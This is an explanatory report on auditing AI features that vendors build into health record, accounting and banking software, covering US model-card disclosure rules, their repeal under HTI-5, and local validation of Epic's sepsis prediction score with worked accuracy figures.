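# Auditing the AI That Vendors Build into Health Record, Accounting and Banking Software

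## What embedded AI features are and who controls them

Hospitals, companies and banks keep their official records in software licensed from a small number of large vendors. Those vendors now build AI into the software: scores that warn of illness or fraud, drafted messages, summaries of long files, and agents that place orders or post entries. An embedded AI feature is an AI function that a record system's own vendor builds into it. The customer does not buy the feature separately and may receive it in an ordinary software update.

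Auditing such a feature means finding out what it does, whether it does that well enough on the customer's own patients, invoices or payments, and whether anyone would notice if it stopped doing so. The customer is responsible for the results but did not make the feature, and may have no right to inspect how it works.

### Record systems and the AI inside them

A hospital keeps diagnoses, test results, orders and notes in its electronic health record (EHR). Epic and Oracle Health are the largest US suppliers. A nurse who opens a patient's chart may see a model's estimate of the patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Companies keep their accounts, purchasing and staff records in an enterprise resource planning (ERP) system, from vendors such as SAP, Oracle and Workday. An accountant who opens a supplier's invoice there may find that the software has suggested which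 ledger account to charge. A bank keeps its accounts on a core banking platform, which posts every transaction. A few core service providers supply the platforms for most US banks. A clerk about to release a payment may see a fraud flag on it.

None of these three people opened an AI product. The output appeared on a screen they already use all day, and they may not know a model produced it.

The sepsis score and the fraud flag come from predictive features, which turn data in the record into a score or a class. A score triggers no warning until someone sets an alert threshold, and the software then warns the user about any score at or above it. A lower threshold catches more true cases but also interrupts staff with more false alarms. An auditor can check a predictive feature by comparing its past scores with what later happened to the patients or payments.

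Generative features write text, such as a draft reply or a chart summary. Two good summaries of the same chart can have almost no sentences in common, so there is no single right answer to compare against. Someone has to check the text against the record for errors and for omissions, which are harder to find.

Agentic features act in the record system. According to *The VIBE-HI framework*, a paper on AI-written software in health care, Oracle Health added autonomous order creation to its clinical agent in February 2026. In March Epic announced Agent Factory, a platform that lets any member of a health system's staff configure agents without writing code. An agent's mistake may enter the record before anyone reads it, so the auditor also needs a log of every action and a way to reverse each one.

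Some products fall into more than one class. Epic's Ergo Visit summarises a patient's information, finds patterns across the record and guides the clinician through the appointment (Hughes, 2026, *Epic targets outpatient visits with new AI tool*). An auditor who checked only its summaries would miss the other two functions.

### From the model's maker to the user's screen

Some electronic health record (EHR) software uses AI to draft replies to patients. When a patient writes through the hospital's website to ask, say, whether to stop a blood thinner before a tooth extraction, the EHR drafts an answer for a nurse or doctor to edit and send. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) analysed the American Hospital Association's 2025 survey and found that 42% of hospitals used AI for such messages. Of those, 77% got the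 tool only from their EHR developer.

The language model behind a feature often comes from an outside developer such as OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. The developer knows what went into the training and what changed between versions, and it decides when to retire a version. It usually does not know how the hospital's patients fared, and the hospital may have no contract with it. Predictive features often involve no outside developer because the EHR vendor trains the model itself, as Epic did with its sepsis score.

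Hospitals can also buy AI directly from a model developer. *What CIOs need to trust ChatGPT's Epic integration* (Bruce, 2026) reports that OpenAI's ChatGPT for Healthcare has a new integration with Epic. Such a product does not meet the definition of an embedded feature, because the hospital buys it separately and can drop it without changing its EHR.

The record system vendor turns the model into a feature by choosing the model version, writing the standing instructions sent with each patient's message, and deciding which parts of the chart to include. These choices can matter as much as the model. If a draft reply ignores the patient's kidney disease, the model may have overlooked it, or the vendor's software may never have passed the diagnosis along. The vendor is best placed to tell which happened. It can also compare results across many customers, which no single hospital can do.

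The vendor sets the release date, the default settings and what customers may change. Hughes reports that Ergo Visit went live first at Ochsner Health, a Louisiana health system, while five physicians elsewhere piloted it. Hospitals that adopt the tool later know that others have tried it, but whether they also get error rates from those trials depends on what the vendor and the early users choose to share. When the model runs on somebody else's servers, later changes to it may reach users without the customer installing anything. *Operationalizing AI-Enabled Cardiovascular Biomarkers*, a framework for putting AI heart tests into clinical use, therefore advises each institution to keep its own record of the version it is running.

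The customer then configures the feature. For drafted replies, this can mean choosing which clinics get them and which kinds of message trigger them. For a sepsis score, it means setting the threshold and deciding who receives the alerts. Unlike the companies further up the chain, the hospital knows its patients and staffing. Under the same framework, vendors may supply documentation and updates, but the institution is responsible for authorising and overseeing local use. Many institutions are poorly equipped to do this. Pennic (2026), in *CCM and KLAS Research Report*, reports that 93% of health systems deploy AI and that fewer than half have dedicated data environments for testing it.

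The nurse or doctor makes the final decision to send the draft, rewrite it or throw it away. They know the patient and are the most likely to spot a wrong answer, but they have little reason to know which model wrote it or what errors it usually makes. Three-quarters of clinicians lack guidance on the AI in Epic's EHR, according to *KLAS Arch Collaborative 2026 Report* (Pennic, 2026). Technical disclosure would help them only indirectly. Michael Craige, who runs the company Precoh, argues in *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI*, published in The Regulatory Review, that standard facts about a model mainly serve hospital purchasing officers and quality committees, who need them to compare vendors and audit models already in use. He seems right about who can act on such facts, since a nurse with forty messages to answer cannot.

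So the people who best know how the feature works are at one end of the chain, and those who best know whether its output was correct are at the other. An agentic feature can remove the last step, and with it the person most likely to catch the error.

### Four powers over a feature

A customer, an outside auditor or a regulator can do four things about an embedded AI feature: inspect it, validate it, monitor it and switch it off.

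Inspecting an embedded AI feature requires facts about it, including its purpose, inputs, underlying data and current version. It also requires logs that show which output a given user saw on a given day and what the user did next. Vendors hold most of the facts, and customers often have trouble producing the logs. *The VIBE-HI framework* cites a 2025 survey of 650 hospital leaders in which only 22% were confident that they could produce a complete AI audit trail within 30 days. The shortage of facts is not limited to the United States. *When Innovation Leaves People Behind*, a paper on commercial digital health, notes that the procurement rules of Britain's National Health Service do not require makers to disclose their proprietary datasets or training procedures in full. Buyers there rely largely on evidence from the manufacturer.

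Validation tests whether a feature works for its intended use. Local validation uses the customer's own data. External validation uses data from a different setting or group of patients than the developer used to build the model, and it carries more weight when people independent of the developer do the testing. A feature that did well in the vendor's tests may do worse at a particular hospital, whose patients may be older or sicker and whose staff may record things differently. A hospital can measure a feature's errors without knowing how the model works, as long as it can store the feature's outputs and match them with outcomes. Ideally, it has time to do this before the feature goes live.

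Monitoring repeats the measurement afterwards, because a feature that passed in January can fail in June if the vendor has changed the model, the laboratory has bought a new analyser or the mix of patients has shifted. *Operationalizing AI-Enabled Cardiovascular Biomarkers* treats each of these changes as a reason to reassess, and asks institutions to decide on warning signs beforehand, such as a rise in false alarms or missed cases. Everson, Nong and Richwine (2025), in *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals*, note that most US hospitals reported incomplete local evaluation and monitoring of their predictive AI. They worry that some of the hospitals quickest to adopt generative AI are poorly prepared to help govern it.

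Switching off can be complicated, although it sounds like the simplest of the four. It may cover the whole institution, one department or one use, and it may be available to the customer or only to the vendor. Staff must also still be able to do the work the old way. If an agent has placed orders for six months, those orders remain when it stops, and someone has to decide which of them to review.

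A customer can have one of these powers without the others. Many hospitals can turn off a feature that they cannot inspect, but unless they have measured its errors, they must base that decision on complaints and hunches. A customer that monitors a feature well but cannot turn it off can only ask the vendor for help.

### How many hospitals use these features, and whose

Richwine and colleagues, from the federal Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology and two universities, give the most recent national figures. The American Hospital Association collected answers from 2,203 hospitals between April and October 2025, and the researchers weighted them to represent the country's non-federal acute care hospitals. Of these, 81% used some form of AI, 69% predictive AI and 77% generative AI. The most common generative use was ambient documentation (73%), in which software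 writes the visit note from a recording of the conversation. The most common predictive use was estimating inpatients' health risks (70%).

Those totals include products from outside firms and models that hospitals built themselves. Among hospitals with predictive AI, 74% got at least some of it from their EHR developer, and among those with generative AI, 61% did. Multiplying these shares by the adoption rates gives a better estimate of how common embedded AI is. It suggests that about half of all US hospitals use a predictive feature from their own EHR vendor, and slightly fewer use a generative one.

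The reported share of hospitals with predictive AI integrated into the EHR fell from 71% in 2024 to 57% in 2025, but this may not reflect a real decline. The 2024 calculation left out hospitals that answered "don't know", whereas Richwine and colleagues count them as non-users, and the wording of the question also changed. Generative AI use did grow, but by less than the headline increase. Richwine and colleagues take their 2024 starting figure of 32% from a study of EHR-integrated tools by Everson and colleagues, so the comparable figure for 2025 is 61%, not 77%. The survey also relies on one well-informed person per hospital, only 55% of the hospitals it approached responded, and a "yes" doesn't show how many clinicians use the tool.

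Nearly every hospital has a record system into which a vendor could build AI features. In 2024, over 99% of non-federal acute care hospitals had a federally certified EHR, according to the health IT office's *Non-federal Acute Care Hospital Electronic Health Record Adoption*. Few companies supply these systems. The table compares 2025 estimates from KLAS Research, which surveys buyers of health software, with a federal count for 2024. The estimates were reported in Fierce Healthcare's *Epic grows EHR footprint among small health systems*, and the federal count comes from *Hospital Certified Health IT Developers* (2026).

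| EHR vendor | Share of acute care hospitals, 2025 (KLAS) | Hospitals reporting one of its products, 2024 (federal count of 4,058) |
|---|---|---|
| Epic | 43.7% | 1,951 (48%) |
| Oracle Health | 21.9% | 999 (25%) |
| Meditech | 14.7% | 716 (18%) |
| TruBridge | 7.6% | 362 (9%) |
| Altera Digital Health | 2.9% | 263 (6%) |

The federal percentages are higher partly because a hospital may report products from several developers, while KLAS assigns market share from contracts. Epic leads by a wide margin in both, and KLAS puts its share of hospital beds at 56.9% because its customers tend to be large. Three vendors supply about 80% of the hospitals in the KLAS figures.

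A hospital's choice of EHR strongly influences which AI it uses. After adjusting for size, ownership and finances, Richwine and colleagues found that hospitals on Epic were about 20 percentage points more likely than others to use predictive AI, and the gap was similar for generative AI. Among hospitals that used AI, those on Epic were also about 40 points more likely to get it from their EHR developer. The data cannot show whether Epic's tools are better or just easier to get. Either way, Epic's decisions about defaults, disclosure and version changes affect a very large number of patients.

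### Why customers seldom leave

Suppliers normally have a reason to respond to complaints because unhappy buyers can go elsewhere. That pressure is weak for an embedded feature because the same vendor holds the buyer's records. To leave over a bad sepsis prediction feature, a hospital would have to move its patients' charts, rebuild its connections to laboratories and pharmacies, and retrain nearly everyone who works there.

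Decisions about EHRs are "often years in the making", according to KLAS Research's *Uncertainty on Multiple Fronts Slowed EHR Purchases*, and in 2025 only 60 organisations, with 164 hospitals between them, made one. Some of those organisations kept the same vendor. Of 44 customers on Meditech's older software who chose their next system, 84% moved to Meditech's newer one. In a KLAS sample of Oracle Health customers, Fierce Healthcare reports, 30% had no long-term plans to stay, and another 35% either might leave or "want to leave but can't".

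Hospitals do switch record systems. Oracle Health lost a net 56 hospitals in 2025, and Epic won most of its new large-system business from organisations leaving Oracle Health. But organisations take years to decide to switch, and they are judging the whole record system, so a vendor learns very little from their leaving about whether one tool for drafting messages is any good.

A cheaper option is for a hospital to keep its EHR and buy the AI from another company. Among hospitals that use generative AI tools, 85% have at least one from a third party, and 83% of those that use patient-facing chatbots get them only from sources other than their EHR developer. This option works best for tools that need little data from the chart. For features that work inside the record, such as portal replies and discharge summaries, most hospitals use only the EHR vendor's version. Outside products for these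 tasks need access to data that the EHR vendor controls, and Richwine and colleagues cite concerns that EHR developers may restrict rival tools. They suggest that standard data connections could make competition fairer as the connections mature.

Hospitals depended on vendors long before AI. *When is AI “just another innovation”?*, a comparison of AI with other changes in clinical practice, describes this dependence for EHRs and medical devices, then explains what AI adds to it. A vendor that controls an AI tool's updates, training data and monitoring also controls how the tool behaves after the hospital has adopted it. A hospital that depends on a vendor's ordinary database can still rely on it to return the data it stored.

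Most of the public evidence on embedded AI comes from US hospitals. The federal government funds a national survey of their software, and many hospitals employ researchers who test vendors' models and publish the results. Banks and companies also find it hard to change systems, but banks keep their tests of vendors' models internal, and US bank examiners keep their findings confidential. The public record on accounting and banking software is therefore mostly regulators' guidance, vendors' announcements and court cases, with few measured error rates.

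## What hospitals are told about a vendor's model

Since January 2025, US vendors of certified EHRs have had to give hospitals a standard set of facts about every predictive feature they supply. This requirement ends on December 28, 2026. Until then, a hospital can look up who built a vendor's sepsis score, which patients' data they used, and how well the score did in tests. After that, hospitals will get these facts only if the vendor volunteers them or a contract requires them.

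The duty is part of a certification programme that the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the US Department of Health and Human Services, launched in 2010. Private bodies authorised by ONC check vendors' software against a list of criteria. Vendors join voluntarily, but a hospital without a certified EHR loses part of its annual Medicare payment increase, so vendors that want hospital customers have little choice.

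In the HTI-1 rule, published in January 2024, ONC replaced an older criterion for decision support with 45 CFR 170.315(b)(11). According to HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024), vendors already had to supply a tool's bibliographic citation, developer, funding source and release dates. Those facts may be enough for a reminder based on a published guideline, but hospitals can learn almost nothing from them about a model trained on patients' records.

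### Which tools the rule reaches

HTI-1's term for a predictive feature is "predictive decision support intervention". Under the definition quoted in Mintz's *HHS, ONC HTI-1 Final Rule Introduces New Transparency Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), such a tool supports decisions with algorithms or models that "derive relationships from training data". Its output may be a prediction, classification, recommendation, evaluation or analysis. The tool counts however it appears on the screen, and Alabama HIMSS's *Healthcare Reform* lists alerts, order sets, dashboards and patient lists among its possible forms. A vaccine reminder that follows a rule written by experts does not count, because the rule was not learned from data.

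It is less clear whether the rule covers generative features. Lawyers writing in Mondaq's *ONC Final Rule on Health Data, Technology and Interoperability Focuses on AI* thought that large language models would probably qualify when the EHR vendor supplies them and clinicians use them to support decisions. On that reading, the rule covers a chart summary that a doctor reads before choosing a treatment. It is harder to tell whether it covers software that writes up the visit afterwards, which is the most common use of generative AI in hospitals.

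The vendor must also have supplied the tool. ONC treats a tool as part of the vendor's product if the vendor explicitly offered customers the technical capability to use it, whoever developed it. An EHR vendor that builds a decision support feature on another company's language model must give the hospital the disclosures. If the hospital builds its own model or buys one separately from a start-up, the EHR vendor provides only blank fields for the hospital to fill in.

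### The 31 source attributes

ONC's *Decision support interventions* (2025) explains the criterion to vendors. For predictive tools, it lists 31 source attributes in nine groups, and the vendor must describe each attribute in plain language.

| Group | Attributes | What the vendor must state, for example |
|---|---|---|
| Details and output | 4 | Who developed the tool, who funded it, and what its output value means |
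| Purpose | 4 | Intended use, patients and users, and whether it "informs, augments, replaces clinical management" |
| Cautioned uses | 2 | "Known risks, inappropriate settings, inappropriate uses, or known limitations" |
| Development | 4 | "Exclusion and inclusion criteria that influenced the training data set" |
| Fairness process | 2 | Approaches "to manage, reduce, or eliminate bias" |
| External validation | 4 | Where the testing took place, and the "party that conducted the external testing" |
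| Measured performance | 5 | Validity and fairness in data from the training source and in outside data |
| Ongoing maintenance | 4 | How often the vendor checks validity, and "validity of intervention in local data" |
| Updates | 2 | How often the vendor updates the model and corrects its performance |

The vendor may mark 11 of the 31 items as unavailable, including all four on external validation, the performance figures from outside data and the results in local data. So a vendor that has never tested its model on patients from elsewhere can comply by saying so. The disclosure is still useful because a purchasing committee can ask why the vendor hasn't done that testing.

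A vendor must also manage the risks of the predictive tools it supplies. *Unveiling Progress*, by Drummond Group, a firm that tests and certifies health software, divides this work into risk analysis, risk mitigation and governance. The analysis must cover validity, reliability, robustness, fairness, intelligibility, safety, security and privacy. Vendors must publish a summary of these practices, but they have to show the attributes only to customers.

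The software must let designated hospital staff activate predictive tools, change the source attributes and add new ones. A hospital that has tested a score on its own patients can record the result next to the vendor's figures, where the next committee to review the tool will find it.

### Reading the attributes of a sepsis score

The Duke Institute for Health Innovation (DIHI) wrote its first one-page "Model Facts" label, an early example of this kind of disclosure, for a sepsis model called Sepsis Watch. HTI-1 cited the label several times. DIHI's *'Model Facts' v2 label for HTI-1 compliance* updates it to cover the rule's 31 attributes.

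In a hypothetical example, a rural hospital with 80 beds is deciding whether to turn on a vendor's sepsis score. The vendor trained the score on patients at three large teaching hospitals and counted a patient as having had sepsis if the hospital had billed for it. One of the model's inputs is whether a doctor has already ordered antibiotics.

The description of the training data and its relevance to the intended setting should show whether the model learned from a very different kind of hospital. If the external validation fields are marked unavailable, nobody has shown that the model works elsewhere. If they are filled in, the hospital can see whether the vendor did the testing itself.

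The other two weaknesses could easily stay hidden. No attribute specifically covers how the vendor decided which past patients had sepsis, so the card may list "risk of sepsis" for a model that predicts billing for sepsis. The attribute on inputs covers only a list of patient characteristics, such as race, sex, date of birth and social circumstances, so the vendor need not mention that the model uses antibiotic orders. A doctor who has ordered antibiotics probably already suspects an infection, so many of the score's correct warnings in testing would have come too late to help.

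The performance figures have a gap too, because the criterion requires a measure of validity without saying which. Vendors often report the area under the curve, which is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen patient with sepsis above a randomly chosen patient without it. A hospital cannot work out from this number how many false alarms to expect at a given alert threshold. Even a card that gives error rates at a threshold can mislead, because the share of alerts that are correct also depends on how common sepsis is at the hospital. Suppose two hospitals, each with 10,000 patients, receive the same card, which says the score catches 60% of sepsis cases and wrongly flags 10% of other patients. If 5% of patients at the first hospital develop sepsis, it gets 300 correct alerts and 950 false ones, so about one alert in four is right. If only 2% develop it at the second, that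 hospital gets 120 correct alerts and 980 false ones, so about one in nine is right.

### What disclosure leaves out

The attributes describe the model but do not include its code, its weights (the numbers it learned in training) or the patient records it learned from. A hospital therefore cannot rebuild the model or check for itself that the training data were as described.

Certification tests whether the software can show the fields and let staff edit them, not whether the descriptions are true. It also sets no minimum for the model's accuracy, so a poor model that is truthfully described can pass.

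The criterion also requires software to export users' feedback on rule-based alerts, with the action taken, the user, the date and the location, but it does not require this for predictive tools. If an auditor needs logs from a predictive tool, the hospital has to arrange them with the vendor.

### The right to publish test results

A hospital that cannot learn enough from the vendor may learn more from other hospitals, if they are free to talk. EHR contracts have sometimes contained gag clauses, which forbid customers from discussing a product's faults or showing its screens. Congress restricted such clauses in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016. The ONC rule that implements this part of the act, 45 CFR 170.403, bars developers of certified health IT from restricting communication about their products' usability, interoperability or security, users' experiences with the products, how people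 have used them, or the developers' business practices in exchanging health data.

This protects most results of a local validation. A hospital that finds that a sepsis score missed half the cases can publish that figure, along with the alert counts and the threshold it used, and the vendor cannot enforce a contract term that forbids this. Protection is strongest for reports of hazards and adverse events to government agencies, accreditors and patient safety organisations.

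The vendor may still restrict disclosure of parts of the product that users do not see, which would include source code and probably a model's weights. It may also protect its intellectual property, though it cannot block fair use, and may prohibit people from altering screenshots beyond resizing or annotating them. Researchers are therefore freer to report how a model performed than how it works.

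The rule applies only to developers of certified health IT. It does not help a company that tests the fraud model in its accounting software, or a bank that tests one in its core platform, if the licence forbids publishing the results.

### The proposal to end the requirement

On December 29, 2025, when the source attribute requirement had been in force for almost a year, the department proposed to abolish it. The proposal, called HTI-5, would have removed 34 of the certification programme's 60 criteria and revised seven, according to ONC's fact sheet *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*. One revision was to "fully remove" what the agency called the AI model card requirements. The proposal would also have removed the vendor's risk management duties, according to Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026).

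The agency's main reason was that it saw no sign of anyone using the cards. It argued that most clinicians lack the time or technical background to use them, and it knew of no public evidence that "a single doctor, nurse, or administrator" had opened or changed one attribute. It had found no research showing that the requirement improved hospitals' choice or use of AI. It also cited executive orders, the burden on innovation, and EHR developers' complaint that other companies selling similar health AI faced no such rule. A year earlier, the same office had promoted the cards in ONC's *DSI Benefits for Clinicians* (2024), which encouraged clinicians to tell their leaders and EHR developers to "show me the source attributes!"

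Attorney General Rob Bonta objected in a February 27 letter (California Department of Justice, 2026), drawing on an inquiry into hospital algorithms that his office opened in August 2022. Many of the hospitals it questioned said they relied on the vendor's assurance that a tool was ethical and unbiased. They generally had little insight into how vendors built their models. Some had removed race from the data but did not report checking whether bias remained.

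Bonta also pointed to the Coalition for Health AI, a group of health systems and technology companies. The coalition collected over 150 responses from its members, about 90% of which rated AI transparency as important. It later deployed its own model cards in 36 health systems. Bonta argued that the agency should improve the federal cards if providers find them hard to use.

This is good evidence that hospitals want the information, but weaker evidence that they used the federal cards. The inquiry began more than two years before the requirement took effect, and the coalition's members had already chosen to join a group devoted to responsible AI. Deploying a card also does not show that anyone changed a decision because of it, and Bonta names no hospital that rejected or adjusted a tool after reading its attributes.

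The agency's case has a similar weakness. The cards sit inside hospitals' own software, so only hospitals and vendors can count how often staff open them, and a year is very little time to do that and publish the results. The lack of public evidence of use after one year is about what one would expect whether or not committees were reading the cards.

Bonta's most practical objection concerned civil rights law. Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act bars health providers from discriminating, and its regulations require them to make reasonable efforts to identify decision tools that use race, sex, age or disability as inputs. The source attributes supplied much of that information. Without the cards, the hospital still has this duty, but the vendor no longer has to help it comply. Bonta's best-known example of bias was a widely used algorithm that underestimated Black patients' needs because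 it treated past health costs as a measure of illness. But a bad choice of what to predict, like the billing codes in the imaginary sepsis score, might not show up on a card.

The developers' complaint about unequal treatment has some merit, since most hospitals that use generative AI have at least one tool from an outside company, and the rule does not cover tools that the EHR vendor does not supply. Bonta replied that certification influences the whole market and that the agency should not settle for the "lowest common denominator". But ONC sets standards for certified products, so it could not have used this programme to require the cards from every seller of health AI.

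### The final rule and the position in December 2026

ONC released the final HTI-5 rule on October 26, 2026. It is narrower than the proposal, and one report describes it as significantly scaled back (Landi, 2026, *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements*). It removes 14 certification criteria, revises seven and leaves 39 intact (Pennic, 2026, *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*). ONC put off its decisions on the rules against information blocking, or obstructing the exchange of health data (Vaidya, 2026, *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*).

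The final rule does, however, remove the model cards (the source attributes for predictive tools), along with the risk management duties and the requirement that vendors keep both up to date. *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*, a report to Congress by its audit office, GAO, gives the effective date as December 28, 2026, with a few amendments following on January 1, 2027. As of early December, the requirements are still law but will end in about three weeks.

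A large majority of public commenters opposed the removal, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), an essay on the rule. Some argued, much as Michael Craige did, that the cards mainly serve hospital committees. ONC acknowledged the value of transparency but maintained that clinicians rarely opened the cards during care, that compliance costs discouraged investment, and that the safety of algorithms is a matter for the FDA and the nondiscrimination rule. The point about clinicians does not answer these commenters, since a committee may read a card once, before purchase, and never need it at the bedside. Relying on the FDA leaves a gap because many decision support tools fall outside its review of medical devices.

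The department expects the whole rule to save $1.55 billion, or $108.1 million a year, and the model cards account for only part of that. The EHR Association (2026), which represents EHR vendors, welcomed several of the changes without mentioning the cards.

HTI-5 revises the decision support criterion but keeps it, and the rule does not stop vendors from continuing to publish model cards. The protection against gag clauses also appears unchanged. ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), the text of the final rule, lists changes to five of the conditions that developers must meet, and the condition on communications is not among them.

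From December 28, a hospital that wants the 31 attributes will have to negotiate for them. Nonalgorithmic recommends writing them into the purchase agreement and requiring them again with every model update. Negotiating this is easier for a large health system choosing a new EHR than for a small hospital in the middle of a long contract, which has little to bargain with. Any hospital can save a copy of the existing cards before the deadline. A later version of a sepsis score may come without a card, but the saved card would at least record what the vendor said about the model when the hospital turned it on.

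## Testing a vendor's predictive model on local patients: the Epic sepsis score

Even a complete model card reports how a score performed on other hospitals' patients, so a hospital has to test the score on its own patients to learn how it performs there. Epic's sepsis score probably has the fullest public record of such tests. Epic released the first version in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. Outside researchers have since published about ten tests of that version and its 2022 revision.

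In studies of the first version of the Epic sepsis score alone, the area under the curve (AUC) ranges from 0.47, slightly worse than a coin toss, to 0.87, which is good. Some of that spread reflects real differences between hospitals, but much of it comes from how the researchers ran the tests.

### What to measure

Sensitivity is the share of patients with sepsis that the score flags. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged patients who have sepsis. Specificity is the share of patients without sepsis that the score does not flag. All three depend on the alert threshold.

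The AUC measures how well the model ranks patients and covers every threshold at once, which makes it useful for comparing two models.

Calibration is the match between predicted and actual risk. If a well-calibrated model gives 100 patients a 20% risk each, about 20 of them should fall ill. A model can rank patients well and still be badly calibrated, since doubling every predicted risk leaves the ranking unchanged. Epic's score runs from 0 to 100 and looks like a percentage, but Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) point out in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* that a patient who scores 60 on the revised version does not have a 60% risk of sepsis.

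### The steps of a local validation

The hospital's team first has to decide which patients count as having had sepsis, because no single test settles this and there are several official definitions. Dutta and colleagues ran the revised model at the nine hospitals of Mass General Brigham in 2024 and checked its scores for the same 198,494 hospital visits against three of these definitions.

| Definition | Main use | Visits with sepsis | AUC |
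|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | Research and model building | 5,832 (2.9%) | 0.89 |
| SEP-1 | Medicare's hospital quality reporting | 2,366 (1.2%) | 0.94 |
| Adult Sepsis Event | Public health surveillance | 3,881 (2.0%) | 0.85 |

The definition must also give a time of onset, because a warning that comes after onset is of little use. Once the team has written a database query to find the cases, someone should read a sample of charts to check that it finds the right ones, as Dutta and colleagues did with 35 charts.

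The team then has to choose which scores to judge. Epic's model produces a new score every 15 minutes, or nearly 700 for a patient who stays a week. Most researchers take each patient's highest score before onset and check whether it crossed the threshold. The alternative is to judge every score separately by whether sepsis followed within, say, eight hours. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) used both methods to test the revised model on 31,951 hospitalisations at the three hospitals of Tufts Medicine. The AUC was 0.86 by the first method and 0.62 by the second. The share of alerts that were correct was 14.5% by the first method and about 4% by the second, or 24 false alerts for every true one.

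The first method makes the model look better than it is. For patients with sepsis, Tuttle and colleagues took the highest score in the eight hours before onset, so they didn't count a false alarm on Monday in a patient who became septic on Thursday. Patients without sepsis also tend to go home sooner, which leaves the model less time to raise a false alarm about them. The second method has its own arbitrary choices, such as the length of the window. Which method suits a hospital depends on how it uses the score. Evaluating the model per patient makes sense if a high score puts a patient on a watch list once, while evaluating each score separately makes sense if every high score interrupts a nurse.

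The team then gathers the scores, either from past records or by running the model silently for a few months, so that the software stores scores but shows them to nobody. Silent running gives a cleaner test. Sepsis-3 treats orders for cultures and antibiotics as signs of suspected infection, so a live alert that prompts a doctor to order both may help create the case it is then counted as predicting. If the hospital trained the model on its own records, it also has to test the model on different ones. Mass General Brigham trained on visits from early 2023 and tested on visits from March to August 2024.

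The next decision is the alert threshold, which affects workload as much as accuracy. Dutta and colleagues found that a threshold of 9 would have caught 82% of Sepsis-3 cases but flagged more than a fifth of all visits, with about one flag in nine correct. Among patients admitted through the emergency department, the best balance was at 18, which caught 69% of cases with about one flag in five correct. A single threshold may therefore not suit every ward, or even any of them.

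Last, the team compares the score with what clinicians already knew. Doctors who suspect sepsis order antibiotics, blood cultures or a test for lactate, a substance that builds up in the blood when organs are short of oxygen. The team can discard every score after the first such order and measure the model's performance again. The new result is closer to what the hospital would gain from the alerts.

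### The Michigan test of 2021

The model became notorious after Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested it and published the results in JAMA Internal Medicine. They studied 27,697 adults with 38,455 hospitalisations at Michigan Medicine between December 2018 and October 2019. They counted a patient as having sepsis if the record met the federal surveillance criteria, or if it combined a sepsis diagnosis code with signs of inflammation and organ dysfunction within six hours of each other. They discarded scores calculated after a clinician had intervened, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*.

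The AUC was 0.63. Epic's own documents gave a range of 0.76 to 0.83, as Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients* reported. At the hospital's threshold of 6, the hospitalisations divided like this:

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score reached 6 | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| Score stayed below 6 | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
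| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

Sensitivity is 843 out of 2,552, or 33%. Positive predictive value is 843 out of 6,971, or 12%. Specificity is 29,775 out of 35,903, or 83%. The model missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases and flagged 18% of all hospitalisations. A nurse would have had to assess about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis.

The 12% belongs to Michigan, where 7% of hospitalisations involved sepsis. With sensitivity *s*, specificity *c* and a share *p* of patients who get sepsis, the predictive value is

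*sp* / (*sp* + (1 − *c*)(1 − *p*)).

If the model had the same error rates as at Michigan, then among 10,000 patients at a hospital where 2% develop sepsis, it would flag 66 of the 200 cases and about 1,670 of the other 9,800 patients, so about 4% of its alerts would be right. At a hospital where 15% develop sepsis, it would flag 495 of 1,500 cases and about 1,450 of the other 8,500 patients, so about 25% would be right. A hospital that planned around Michigan's figure of 12% could therefore overestimate the share of correct alerts by a factor of three or underestimate it by a factor of two.

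In practice, the model's error rates also vary between hospitals. Researchers from Michigan and two other universities compared the first version across nine hospitals, using more than 800,000 patient encounters from 2020 to 2022. It did worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. Sicker patients without sepsis look more like patients who have it, so the hospital with 15% sepsis would probably have a positive predictive value below 25%.

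Hundreds of hospitals had been using the model before anyone outside Epic published these figures. *Augmentation or erosion*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, offers a reason, noting that clinicians see alerts one patient at a time and so cannot judge a model across a population. A nurse who answers a false alarm can at least see the error, but a missed case produces nothing on the screen.

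### Epic's reply

Epic objected mainly to the threshold. In a statement quoted in Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, the company called the researchers' configuration hypothetical. It said a threshold of 6 would suit a rapid response team screening broadly, while a higher one would suit doctors and nurses on the ward. It also said hospitals have to tune the model before they use it.

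As Epic said, each health system has to weigh missed cases against false alarms. But Michigan's hospital operations committee had already chosen a threshold of 6, within Epic's recommended range of 5 to 8, according to *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024). A different threshold would not improve the model's AUC of 0.63, because the AUC covers all thresholds. At Michigan's threshold the model missed two-thirds of sepsis cases, and raising it would have reduced false alarms but missed even more cases.

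The model flagged 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in good time. The researchers pointed out that these were only 7% of the 2,552 sepsis cases, while Epic argued that the hospital might otherwise have missed them. Epic's point is fair, since the model is meant to find patients whom doctors overlook, but it flagged about 38 hospitalisations for each of these 183 patients.

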